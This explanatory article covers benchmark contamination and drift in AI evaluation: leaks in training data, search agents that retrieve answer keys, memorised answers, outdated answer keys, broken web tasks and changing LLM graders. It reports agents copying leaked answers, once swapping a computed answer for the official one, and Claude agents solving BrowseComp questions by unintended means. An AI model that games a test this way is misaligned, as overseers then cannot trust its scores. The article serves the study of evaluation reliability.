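| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | −1.5 |

With about 2,000 blanks, drops this small could be due to chance. But three other models showed drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points on blanks from an earlier collection of mathematics papers. Rewording had a similar effect on programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on problems published after their training cutoffs, but the drop was no longer clear after o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

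Zhang and colleagues also examined OLMo 2, whose training data are public, using 40 papers known to be in those data. They estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by an AI model. A steady score across the cutoff therefore does not prove that the model never saw the source. Having seen the source may not be a problem, because the model still has to work out the answer to a new question about it.

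A fall after the cutoff has several possible causes besides leaks:

- **Missing knowledge.** The model can't know about later events. On questions about the news, GPT-4o-mini did 7.6 points worse after its cutoff, and still 5.0 points worse when o4-mini had reworded them.
- **Harder questions.** The later questions may simply be more difficult. The reverse can happen too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that recent papers may yield easier questions, which would hide a fall.
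- **Changed facts.** The model may give an answer that was right when its training ended and has since become wrong.

Testing models with different training cutoffs on the same questions helps to show why accuracy fell on the newer ones. If the questions became harder in January 2024, every model should do worse from that month on. If each model's accuracy drops at its own cutoff instead, harder questions are unlikely to be the cause. Giving the models a passage with the necessary facts removes most of the effect of missing or outdated knowledge. The same weights answered the older and newer questions, so the fall in accuracy can't mean that the model has got worse.

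### When an agent finds the answer key

A model with web access can find a test's answers even if its training data contained none of them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three Perplexity agents did this. They checked the agents' sources for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On one HLE question, an agent calculated a wrong answer, found the official one and gave that instead.

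On GPQA, the agents did no better on the questions with leaked answers than on the rest. But the leaked questions may have been harder, which could hide any benefit from the leaks, so Han and colleagues asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by about 15%, and one agent showed an effect on GPQA too. If the 15% means percentage points, the leaks added only about half a point to the whole HLE score, which matters mainly when testers rank models with very close scores.

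Blocking one site doesn't stop every leak. The agents scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA when they could read only pages dated before a benchmark's release than when they had unrestricted search. Some of the later pages may have contained leaked answers, though others may just have been useful. The search tool also matters, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. If an operator changes its search supplier, its system's score could change because the new supplier finds more or fewer of the leaks.

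Leaks are far more common in medicine, where exam-preparation sites copy old questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved about 24% of the questions along with their answers. It got 95% of those right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks added about 2.4 percentage points to its score.

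The largest effect that Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 HLE questions. It seems to come from comparing the overall score of 24.8% with the 20.8% on questions where the search results showed no sign of a benchmark page. But the agent retrieved the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, so retrieved answers can't have added more than about 2 points to the overall score.

A benchmark page in the search results is weak evidence that the agent benefited. On MedMCQA and MedQA, another set of exam questions, the agent did worse when such a page appeared, perhaps because it searches longer when a question is hard. Even frequent leaks of full answers may hardly affect the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored only two points higher with search (99%) than without (97%).

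With this kind of leak, a worse web can produce a better score. Sites that mass-copy exam questions add nothing for most readers, yet they help an agent that is taking the exam. Suppose an assistant answers 60% of a public test correctly in spring and does equally well on customers' questions. By autumn, pollution has lowered its accuracy on both to 58%. Meanwhile, copies of 6% of the test questions have appeared online, and it gets 95% of those right. Its test score is

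$$0.06\times 95+0.94\times 58\approx 60.2$$

The test shows no decline, although customers are getting worse answers. If the operator then blocks the copied pages, the score falls by about 2 points, so the filter seems to have done harm.

Testers also have to decide what to do with the affected questions. Anthropic identified 11 BrowseComp questions that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved by unintended means. It blocked the leaks and asked the questions again, and the agents still got eight right. This lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9% and penalised the agents for eight questions they could answer without the leaks.

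### Passing a search test from memory

An agent can also do well on a search benchmark by answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of recent models, without any tools, on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of hard search questions. A question counted as correct if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score, 20.4%.

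The researchers point out that a model with broad knowledge could do this without having seen the questions, but that doesn't rule out leaks. MiniMax M2.5 is the smallest of the open models they tested, and a small model would not normally be expected to know the most.

The researchers then let the models search BrowseComp-Plus's fixed collection after removing every page that supported a correct answer. The models could still have given any answers they remembered, but their average accuracy fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. In ordinary searches of the same collection, more than half of the models' queries contained ideas that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. The models often seem to have guessed an answer and then searched for confirmation.

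A score on such a benchmark therefore depends on both what the model learned in training and what it can find by searching. If an operator's search tool gets somewhat worse, a model that can guess many answers may still find enough evidence to confirm them and keep its score up. Switching to a model that has memorized more facts may raise the score even if the new model is no better at searching.

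To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one obscure fact published in the 90 days before they built the test. All eleven models scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp.

| Accuracy with search (%) | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
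| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 |

DeepSeek V3.2 came last of the eleven models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. An operator that switched from one test to the other would see scores fall by 14 to 36 points, depending on the model, even though neither the model nor the web had changed.

People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions aren't generally harder. They may still be harder for the agents, if recent and obscure pages are difficult to find with a tool that returns ten results at a time. Models trained on text from 2026 will be able to answer some of the new questions without searching, so testers would have to repeat the closed-book test with each new model.

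### Answer keys that go out of date

Some correct answers change after the testers write them down. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with information found online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the recorded answers no longer matched. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses the mark. GPT-4o-mini lost marks this way on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

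Those figures are rough. The automatic search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time. On Natural Questions, the answer key was outdated for 24.2% of the time-sensitive questions, and GPT-4o-mini supposedly gave the current answer to almost all of those. But GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024, so it couldn't have been up to date on nearly every fact that had changed by July 2025. Some of the mismatches are probably differences in wording.

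An outdated answer key can make a newer model look worse because it knows more recent facts. If 5% of a test's answers have changed, and the old model gives the old answers while the new model gives the new ones, the new model loses 5 percentage points for answers that are now correct.

An operator that stored both models' answers can correct this without rerunning either model, by updating the key and re-grading each answer against the facts on the day the model gave it. If a test uses saved documents, the key should date from the same time as the documents. When Jiang and colleagues gave a Qwen model the old background passages that come with one of the benchmarks, its answers moved away from current facts and towards the old key. Those answers would be correct in a test of how well the model reads.

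### Live-web tasks that stop working

Some tests send an agent to real websites to book a flight or look up a figure, and the sites change. *WebFovea* (2026) tested its agent on 100 such tasks. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and in 16 the site was unreachable from the researchers' network. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 47% of an older set of tasks had become impossible or had outdated reference solutions.

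When tasks can no longer be completed, testers handle them in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the company Browser Use dropped 55 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark as impossible, though many were merely difficult. Another company, Skyvern, made some tasks easier, for instance by accepting a recipe with 4.5 stars where the original task required five. An agent that completes 400 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks scores 62.2%. If its makers drop 55 tasks that it failed, its score rises to 68.0%.

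*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends removing a task for every system once it stops working, and recalculating all earlier scores. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes plans to check its tasks by hand at regular intervals and archive every earlier version of the benchmark. These measures keep the scores comparable, but they don't show how much a site's redesign has affected the tasks that still work.

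Re-running an old model alongside a new one helps separate a change in the system from a change in the benchmark. If last year's model has dropped from 70% to 62% on the same tasks, a new model's 65% is an improvement, even though it is below the old 70%. *RMSWeb* (2026) evaluates all its models within the same period for this reason. Re-running the old model can't show whether the tasks broke or the web got worse, so a person still has to attempt some of the failed tasks. A dated screenshot saved with each reference answer, as *WebFovea* suggests, makes that check much easier.

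### A different grader

Many tests now use an AI model to grade the answers, and that model can change too. A newer version isn't always stricter, though operators often assume it will be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially built set of proposals, but on a broader set the difference could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a different comment on each one.

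The right correction depends on how the new grader's scores differ from the old one's. If it scores everything higher or lower by the same amount, a fixed adjustment is enough. If it ranks the answers differently, the operator has to re-grade the old answers. If it gives nearly everything the same score, it is useless for that test. The average score doesn't show which case applies, so Zhang and Yang recommend first trying a new grader on a fixed set of examples, using about 200 calls. The examples should come from the operator's own subject, because the Mistral model that failed on proposals could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

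Re-grading stored answers is the most direct way to measure the effect of a changed grader. If a stricter grader did account for 3 of the 14 points lost in the earlier web example, the autumn grader would give the saved spring answers 77% instead of 80%, leaving 11 points to divide between the model and the web. This works even if the old grader is no longer available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lost access to one of its graders in the middle of the study when a provider restricted it.

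A service that grades answers continuously needs an earlier warning that its grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers, called anchors, and regularly having the current grader score them again. Because changes to the assistant or the web can't alter the anchors, a change in their scores means the grader has changed.

Li simulated changes to the grader using real grades. When the grader switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the assistant, but this was an easy test, since the new grader was more lenient and the monitor for the assistant reacts only to falling scores. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test, and the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset.

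The method needs many anchors and frequent checks. In another simulation, the grader became harsher while the assistant stayed the same. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth answer, the method correctly attributed the drop in scores to the grader in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth answer, it wrongly attributed the drop to the assistant in 48 of the 60, because the falling scores set off the alarm for the assistant long before the anchors could show that the grader had changed.
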